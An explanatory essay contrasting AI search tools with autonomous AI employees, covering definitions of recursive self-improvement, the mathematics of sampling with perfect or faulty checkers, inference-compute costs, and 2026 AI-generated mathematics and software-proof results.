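# AI as a Search Tool and AI as an Autonomous Employee: What Self-Improvement Would and Would Not Imply

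## What separates an AI search tool from an AI employee?

An artificial intelligence (AI) search tool finds an answer to a problem that someone else has specified, usually by making many attempts and checking each one. An autonomous AI employee would interpret loose goals, choose its own tasks, judge its own results and keep learning for months with little supervision. Search tools exist and have become very good, but it is much less clear whether anyone has an autonomous employee or soon will. One popular view is that search tools will develop into autonomous employees more or less on their own, as computing power increases, methods become more efficient and AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Judging this view requires care with terms, because people use the same words for different things.

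A software company might ask an AI to "make this routine run faster on this test" or to "look after our software's performance this year".

The speed request is a well-specified task because the goal, the materials and the test of success are all given at the start. The worker rewrites the code, runs it, times it, keeps the fastest version that still gives correct output, and repeats. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives almost the same task to every new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a version in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The multiples depend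 heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has, as Anthropic points out, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52.

The year-long request is open-ended, so part of the job is deciding what to do and what counts as success. Nobody has said which routines matter, whether "performance" means speed, cost or fewer crashes, or how much engineering time a faster page is worth. The slow part may turn out to belong to another team. Much of the job is defining specific tasks, such as "make this routine run faster on this test", and then giving them to a person or a search tool.

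### Five differences of degree

The most obvious difference is who sets the goal. Anthropic describes how its own staff take on more of this responsibility with experience. New employees get specific tasks, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In mid-2026, Anthropic considered Claude able to find a method for an underspecified problem, but still saw large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

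A search tool and an employee also differ in who judges their success. A checker is anything that tells whether a proposed answer is right, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a suite of software tests or a human reviewer. In the speed request, the checker is a correctness test plus a stopwatch. Schmid observes in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that current systems work best when an outside evaluator stays fixed, because they can search against a standard they don't control. The employee has no such evaluator for most of the year, so it has to judge for itself whether its work is going well, and it can get both the work and the assessment wrong at the same time.

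Feedback also arrives much faster for a search tool than for an employee. If a timing run takes ten seconds, one machine can test 8,640 versions of the routine in a day. A decision to reorganise the company's software yields one result, perhaps in December when traffic peaks, and nobody can rerun the year with the other choice. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects machines to become superhuman in fields where software can produce unlimited training data and verify answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world.

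Duration matters separately. Choices made in February limit what is possible in September, and somebody has to remember why they were made.

Finally, an employee has to learn on the job. Within a few months, a good one knows which engineer to ask and which dashboard to distrust, which no training course covered. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) saw this ability as the main thing models lacked. He noted that AI companies were building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet before release, whereas people don't need to practice with every piece of software they might one day use.

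A system can resemble an employee on one of these dimensions and a search tool on another. In an Anthropic project of April 2026, agents built on Claude spent 800 cumulative hours on an open question in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. But people picked the question and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents always had a score to improve. In another incident at Anthropic, training runs started to fail by the tens of thousands after an ordinary software update. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and hardly any instructions, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. But the job was short, and the result was easy to check because the crashes would either recur or stop. Deciding whether to warn a customer about a slowdown takes only a minute, but no test program can grade the decision. A report that a system worked for days, or needed almost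 no instructions, is therefore evidence about only one dimension.

### Two senses of "agency"

The word "agent" blurs the distinction further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, with little to no human oversight. In practice, this is usually a model running in a loop, where it takes an action, receives the result and selects the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes substantial progress on agents that carry out longer tasks more reliably with less oversight.

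People also use "agency" to mean something closer to initiative. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that people should build skills that complement AI, including "agency and taste and judgment" (AI as Normal Technology, *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He means something like seeing what needs doing and being able to do it without being asked, which is plainly different from the ability to take many steps in a row.

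Claude speeding up a piece of code is an agent in the looping sense. It edits, runs, times and repeats, possibly all night, and possibly on a routine that nobody uses. The Singapore definition's phrase about oversight is where the two senses are easiest to confuse. Leaving a system unsupervised is a decision that its owner makes, and any owner can make it today. Being competent to do open-ended work unsupervised is a property of the system. (An older dispute over "tool AI" and "agent AI" was largely about whether software should act at all, so it concerns the looping sense.)

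### Compute and efficiency

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which its developers adjust during training. Training compute is the computation used to build the model. Inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model runs, including for longer reasoning and repeated attempts. For the speed request, doubling inference compute produces roughly twice as many rewrites from the same model. Doubling training compute means training a new model, whose individual rewrites may be better.

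*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a standard measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates in the paper range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on model size and how much of the development process each estimate covers.

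Sample efficiency describes how few examples or trials a system needs to learn something. It is separate from the amount of computation used per example, which a developer could in principle cut tenfold and still need every example. Patel illustrates sample efficiency with robotics. People need very little practice to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. But because developers don't have a system that learns as quickly as people do, he wrote, they have to go into a thousand homes to learn how to pick up dishes or fold laundry. Naam makes the same complaint about language models, which need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience. Sample efficiency hardly matters for the speed request, where the system can easily run many trials, but it matters a great deal for the year-long job, where the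 system can learn from only one December in a year.

### Good's argument and its descendants

The standard source for the idea that machines might improve machines without limit is I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything else. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

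"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process has to wait on something the machine can't supply. The argument is missing a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

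Good's machine is, by definition, better than people at everything before the explosion starts, and the explosion only adds to that competence. This part of his argument gets less attention. Many present-day versions differ from Good's because they involve a system that starts out good at AI research and is supposed to become good at everything.

The process is now called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term Eliezer Yudkowsky used in 2007 for a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, rather than just one program rewriting its own code. Usage varies widely. Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several dozen definitions of RSI and neighbouring ideas since Good. Chen, Wang and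 Qu's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same vocabulary used for fundamentally different ambitions, from a system that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sort the main usages of "self-improvement" by how strong the feedback has to be. Some people, including Patel and Elon Musk, count any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development. Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, requires a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

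These differences explain some apparent contradictions. In mid-2026, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), while Favaro and Clark wrote of RSI that "We are not there yet". The two companies may still have agreed on the facts. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, proposes two terms to distinguish the cases. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion requires the technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as he knows has never happened.

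Autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. An AI system might do all the research but find each advance harder than the last, so that progress slows. People with very good AI assistants might speed up progress for years without handing over control. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid "RSI" as a technical term and study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even with human labour, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed.

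### Three claims that travel together

When people say that AI is improving itself, they may mean that search is getting cheaper and better. The evidence that it is getting cheaper is strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. At those rates, a search that costs $900 today would cost between $1 and $100 a year from now. The decline comes partly from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, as well as from better algorithms. Because the capability is fixed, these estimates measure only the price of an ability that already exists.

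A second claim is that AI research gets automated. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the point when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or because they are slow to change. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That November, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still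 ran the process and used AI mostly as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that more autonomous contributions could come soon. Ball asks who specifies the tasks, and suspects that it is very often human researchers working towards objectives that managers have set.

The claim that AI will become able to do most jobs is a further one. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems and raise benchmark scores, from broad ones, which matter across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones, because the loop that drives them needs only skills useful for improving algorithms. They call this clean split a strong simplification and say that progress on easily checked tasks may eventually spill over to other tasks. Forecasters make a similar distinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No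 Time*, distinguishes AI that fully automates AI research from AI that does all digital tasks, and treats the latter as harder to achieve.

Patel now expects cheaper search and automated research to lead to general competence. In December 2025 he thought it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give machines that ability. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that by November 2026 Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports his prediction that AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Anthropic expects the skills of automated AI research to transfer to the rest of science. Naam doubts that superhuman mathematics brings superhuman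 judgement elsewhere, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that gains on automatically checkable tasks carry over to even the other skills that self-improvement needs. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but not that it leads to a fast takeoff, and Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

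## How does more computing turn into solved problems, and when does it stop helping?

An AI search tool turns computing power into answers by proposing solutions, checking them, keeping the best one and revising it. Suppose the routine in the software company's speed request initially takes 10 seconds. The model proposes a change, such as storing a result that the program keeps recalculating, and the harness runs the correctness tests. If a test fails, the harness discards the new version and gives the model the error message. If every test passes, the harness times the code. If the new version takes 9.2 seconds, it becomes the starting point for the model's next revision. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the gains get too small to be worth paying for.

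Most proposals can be useless without doing much harm. In autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's prediction error falls. Schmid reports that about 700 experiments yielded about 20 changes that carried over to other training runs and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

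### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to use more computing is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps and corrects some of its mistakes. Developers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Alternatively, the harness can put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these as serial and parallel uses of the same amount of computing.

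Guided search uses the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. In evolutionary search, the harness keeps a population of candidate programs, has a model alter the best ones, scores the results and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and according to Schmid it sped up a piece of code used in training the Gemini models by 23%. Teams of agents mix these methods. One copy of a model might divide up a problem while others work on the pieces and another checks their results for errors.

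Guidance and division of labour can save a lot of computing if something can check partial progress. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete attempt succeeds one time in 1,000. If a checker can confirm each step before the next begins, the model needs about 10 short tries per step, or 30 in all.

### A perfect checker, or none

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

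1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of success, and it takes 459 to reach 99%.

With a perfect checker, this is also the chance of ending up with a right answer, because the harness can stop at the first answer that passes. On average that takes 1/p attempts. METR's note on measuring AI ability (2026) describes the "cost-of-pass", which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At $1 an attempt and p = 1%, a right answer costs $100.

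459 attempts almost certainly include a right answer, but without a checker nobody knows which one it is. A random pick is still right only 1% of the time, because about 1% of the attempts are right no matter how many there are.

Taking the most common answer sometimes works better. If the right answer comes up 1% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up as often, a large enough vote will select it. But if the model makes one particular mistake 5% of the time, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

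Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024) measured how much the checker matters, using models that are now old. On a set of real software faults with automatic tests, one model fixed 15.9% in one attempt each and 56% in 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On mathematics word problems, a small model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when a vote or a separate scoring model chose the final answer, the largest improvement from 100 to 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced right answers to nearly all the remaining problems, but the selection methods mostly failed to find them.

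### A faulty checker

Many checkers let some wrong answers through. A test suite misses bugs, and a human reviewer gets tired. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share p are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1% and f = 5%, 1,000 attempts contain about 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and about 50 of the wrong ones are accepted. So about 10 of the roughly 60 accepted answers are right, or 17%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so 100,000 attempts give the same 17%.

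For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the checker could let through only about one in 9,800 wrong answers. Running the same tests twice doesn't help, but adding a second check does if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two such checks, each with f = 5%, together let through 0.25% of wrong answers, which raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 80%.

The problem gets worse on harder tasks, which are also the ones that need the most attempts. With f still at 5%, an accepted answer is right 95% of the time if p is 50%, but only 2% of the time if p is 0.1%.

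Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They used the short test suites of two coding benchmarks as the checker, and much longer suites to see which accepted programs worked. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were faulty. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

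Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, even though they treated computing as free, and it could be zero when the penalty was large. In the worked example, at 17%, there are about five wrong answers for every right one, so it is better not to try if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much damage as a right answer does good. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would have a higher p on the same exercises. But people also give newer models harder problems, which brings p back down.

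A proof checker is close to the ideal case, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. (It can't tell whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.)

### What a hundredfold fall in price buys

Suppose the price of an attempt falls from $1 to 1 cent while p stays at 1%. A $5 budget then buys 500 attempts instead of 5. The harness returns the first answer that passes the checker, or a random answer if it has no checker.

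| Checker | 5 attempts at $1 | 500 attempts at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.9% right, 95.1% no answer | 99.3% right, 0.7% no answer |
| Faulty (f = 5%) | 4.4% right, 22.0% wrong, 73.6% no answer | 16.8% right, 83.2% wrong |
| None | 1% right, 99% wrong | 1% right, 99% wrong |

With a perfect checker, cheaper attempts make an unlikely solution almost certain. With the faulty checker, they make right and wrong answers each almost four times as likely. The buyer also loses the "no answer" result, which was a useful warning that the problem was hard. With no checker, the buyer can get the same poor answer for a hundredth of the price.

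These figures leave out the cost of checking. Suppose the only reliable check is an expert review that costs $9. If the expert reviews every attempt, a right answer costs $1,000 on average before the price of an attempt falls a hundredfold and $901 afterward, a saving of about a tenth.

Faulty tests are useful here. If free tests with f = 5% run first, the expert sees about six answers for each right one, instead of a hundred. The average cost of a right answer is then about $154 before the price fall and $55 after it. Nearly all of the $55 pays for the expert.

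Checks can also be slow. If each check takes a day and only one machine can run them, 459 checks take 15 months, no matter how cheap computing is.

### When more attempts don't help

This calculation assumes p is known and the same for every problem. In practice, p varies between problems, and a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same ones. Suppose p is 2% for half of a set of problems and zero for the other half. The average is still 1%, but 459 attempts at each problem solve only half of them, instead of the 99% given by the simple formula, and further attempts add almost nothing.

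This changes when it makes sense to give up. If p were known to be 1%, the 101st attempt would be as likely to succeed as the first, but when p is unknown, each failure is evidence that it is low. In the mixed set, a problem still unsolved after 100 attempts has only about a 12% chance of being solvable at all, so the next attempt has about a 0.2% chance of success. Nobody knows p in advance for an unsolved problem. OpenAI (2026) measured how often its models could solve a famous open problem in geometry with different amounts of inference compute, but only after it had a verified proof.

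Sometimes p is too small for repeated sampling to be practical. Brown and colleagues gave one family of small models 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contests, and the models solved none. If p is one in a million, a 99% chance of success takes about 4.6 million attempts, or $46,000 at 1 cent each. At one in a trillion, it would cost $46 billion. A better model can raise p by a large factor, so extra training compute can lead to solutions that no realistic amount of sampling would reach.

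Attempts within a single long run aren't independent, because the model can see what it has already tried. This helps if the model learns from its failures, but it can also get stuck. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit up to 999 answers per run. On three of the benchmarks, at least 92% of runs without feedback ended with budget left over because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

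### Measured returns in 2026

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and gave them far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The gains depended heavily on the kind of task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the test used only 12 of them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, also rose about 12 points when the budget went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On HealthBench, where a grader scores medical conversations against a list of criteria, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. Scores on a software benchmark also rose by only 0.3 points, but its usual budget was already as high as 16 million tokens.

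They also tested the effect of telling a model whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model got this feedback and 9 when it didn't. The 9-point gain overstates what a model could achieve alone, because a run got credit if any of its submissions was right, and a model working alone would have had to pick one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then moved on to a worse one.

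Results also depend on whether the budget goes to one long run or ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget ten ways raised the average chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. Hard mathematics seems to need longer reasoning in a single run, and newer models get more out of a long run.

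AISI reports larger effects in computer security, where an agent can usually tell immediately whether an attack worked. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow security tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. AISI found that agents need more compute for tasks that would take a person longer, and it suspects that extra compute helps less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

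Averages can hide the point at which extra computing stops helping. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten models through 71 long research and engineering tasks, all scored automatically. Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the early and final measurements. But the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, so the later gains came from fewer runs. They then devised a rule that forecasts, at each checkpoint, the gain from the next stretch of work and from the whole remaining budget, and stops the run if neither gain justifies continuing. When they replayed old runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

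### Rising bills and falling prices

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warns against a common misreading of such results. AI companies often plot scores against computing on a scale where each step to the right represents ten times as much computing. A straight line on that chart means that each equal gain takes ten times as much computing as the one before, even though it looks like steady progress. Ord notes that the curves for OpenAI's early reasoning models looked much like those from the brute-force sampling in *Large Language Monkeys*. He guessed that the models did better than brute force, but he couldn't confirm this from the published charts.

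Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that many models go from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark when inference compute rises a hundredfold. If every problem had the same chance of being solved on each independent attempt, the same improvement would take only about seven times as many attempts. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so each tenfold increase in computing tends to make another group of problems solvable.

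Reasoning models improved partly because training taught them to use long chains of reasoning. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was developed from. On three benchmarks, he attributes between 63% and 92% of the improvement to longer reasoning and the rest to better answers at the same length. Users pay for the longer reasoning every time they ask a question.

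These costs can exceed those of human labour. According to Ord's log-x essay, the most expensive version of OpenAI's o3 used about $3,000 of computing on each puzzle, which an untrained person solves for $3. A few months later, after the estimate for the cheaper version was revised upward tenfold, Ord (2025) thought the expensive version's figure was presumably $30,000. For software tasks, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of a run by the number of hours a person would need for the same task. By this measure, o3 cost about $40 per human hour at its most economical task length and $350 at the longest tasks it could manage, compared with about $120 for an engineer. Grok 4's cost per human hour rose from 40 cents to $13. Ord suspects that the OpenAI prices in his data were too high, perhaps by several times, but the other models also cost more per human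 hour on their longest tasks than on mid-length ones.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from an AI research group, objects that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out. Once a model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

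Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms. Epoch AI's earlier work found much larger factors, up to 900, largely because it tracked the price per token and newer models use more tokens. At 5 to 10 times a year, the hundredfold fall in the worked example would take two to three years.

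Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. So Ord and Epoch AI can both be right. A search that is barely affordable today should soon be cheap, while the hardest problem anyone can solve at a given time remains expensive.

Whether a search is worth its price also depends on what a person could do with the same money. METR thinks that on most tasks agents currently do better at low budgets and people do better at high ones, because agents improve quickly at first and then level off. METR (2026) proposes measuring the budget at which people overtake agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. METR's test case is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and it estimates that each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that finds the next 1% for less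 than that is worth running, even if most of its attempts fail.

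## What has AI search solved so far, and what did people supply?

Most of the attempts behind the AI discoveries of 2026 failed. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. They contain solutions to, or progress on, long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the release gives an unusually good idea of how often an AI search tool succeeds and what people have to do for it.

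### The October release

OpenAI's staff chose the problems. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on the New York Times, developers used to test models on exercises like those at the mathematical olympiad for school pupils. Once models could solve those, OpenAI's team built new test sets from unsolved research problems, and this testing produced the October results. If a problem was well known, mathematicians had already stated it precisely.

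People gave the model short instructions. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes an instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture as exceptions to the standard procedure. People also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read.

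The model produced results on about 9.3% of the problems, or 372 of about 4,000. The rate of complete solutions is lower, because some families contain only partial progress. However, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The model may therefore have solved other problems too.

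A stricter count includes only proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 solved problems with such a proof, or 3.2% of everything attempted. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one, which would be 3.9% of the attempts. About 45% of the papers had one in November, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

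None of these rates gives the odds of solving the next open problem. A second run at the 3,628 failures would produce about 337 more results if every problem had a 9.3% chance, but none if the model fails on the same problems every time. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. That list would at least show which kinds of problem the model fails on.

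OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. That figure excludes failed attempts. If those ran equally long, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. Announcements often leave out failed attempts. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results for roughly $2,000 of tokens, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't mention how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

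Earlier systems succeeded less often, although on different problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%. In December 2025, DeepMind tried its research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Of the 200 answers that could be clearly judged, 137 were wrong and only 6.5% were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

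The computer-checkable proofs use Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. The other October papers depend on checking by the model, which spends much of its reasoning on verification, and by human readers. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. People will need much longer than three hours per result to read the rest. One number theorist found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

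### Teams of agents

Google's Teamwork system splits a problem among many agents that work in parallel. According to Mehr News' *هوش مصنوعی گوگل معمای ۹۰ ساله ریاضی را حل کرد*, each agent gets only the files and tools it needs, and separate reviewers check the results without relying on the reasoning that produced them. This should make a reviewer less likely to repeat an agent's mistake.

Researchers at Google and several academic institutions used the system to prove the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, a 2013 problem in information theory. Suppose you know a string of random bits, and someone else has a noisy copy of it. You may record one yes-or-no fact about your string, and you want it to reveal as much as possible about the noisy copy. The conjecture is that no fact reveals more than the value of a single bit. Gemini models helped derive the bounds and produced certificates that a computer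 can check, and the researchers formalized the proof in Lean. People worked on the argument itself here, whereas in October they mostly supplied the problem.

A team can also use far more computing than a single agent. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The work used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI chose the problem partly for commercial reasons. It says it turned its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

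### A faster way to multiply matrices

Most of the computation in AI models is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An AI system that found a faster way to multiply them could in principle speed up the training of its successors.

The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. One of the October results lowered it further, to 2.25. In November, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier reported that month. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion, n^2.37 is about 3 billion and n^2.25 is 1 billion.

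But the exponent leaves out a constant factor. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 steps, it would beat the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. Storing one such matrix would take about 20,000 terabytes at two bytes per number. According to a summary of the results quoted by Mowshowitz, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

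The model solved the problem it was given, which was about the exponent. Theorists care about the exponent, and a proof can settle it. A company that wants cheaper training has to ask for code that runs faster on its own chips, and check the result by timing it. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up came from such a request, but it applied to a single matrix-multiplication routine, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini's total training time fell by only about 1%. Because 9/4 is now known to be the exact exponent, any further savings have to come from the constant factor or the hardware.

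### Proofs about software

In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first fixed bugs it had found. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, while a proof covers every input within its scope. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to be extremely slow; experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

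People still have to decide which property is worth proving, because a library can be free of memory errors and still calculate the wrong tax. The RISC-V proof also has important limits, since it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once.

Mathematicians have found the same gap between what a checker accepts and what people want to know. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so readers of the paper may be studying a different proof from the one Lean checked.

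OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically, and the objection to this result is more serious. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this is a weak form of existence, which the official description of the Millennium problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Lean can't settle this, because the disagreement is about which theorem the prize requires.

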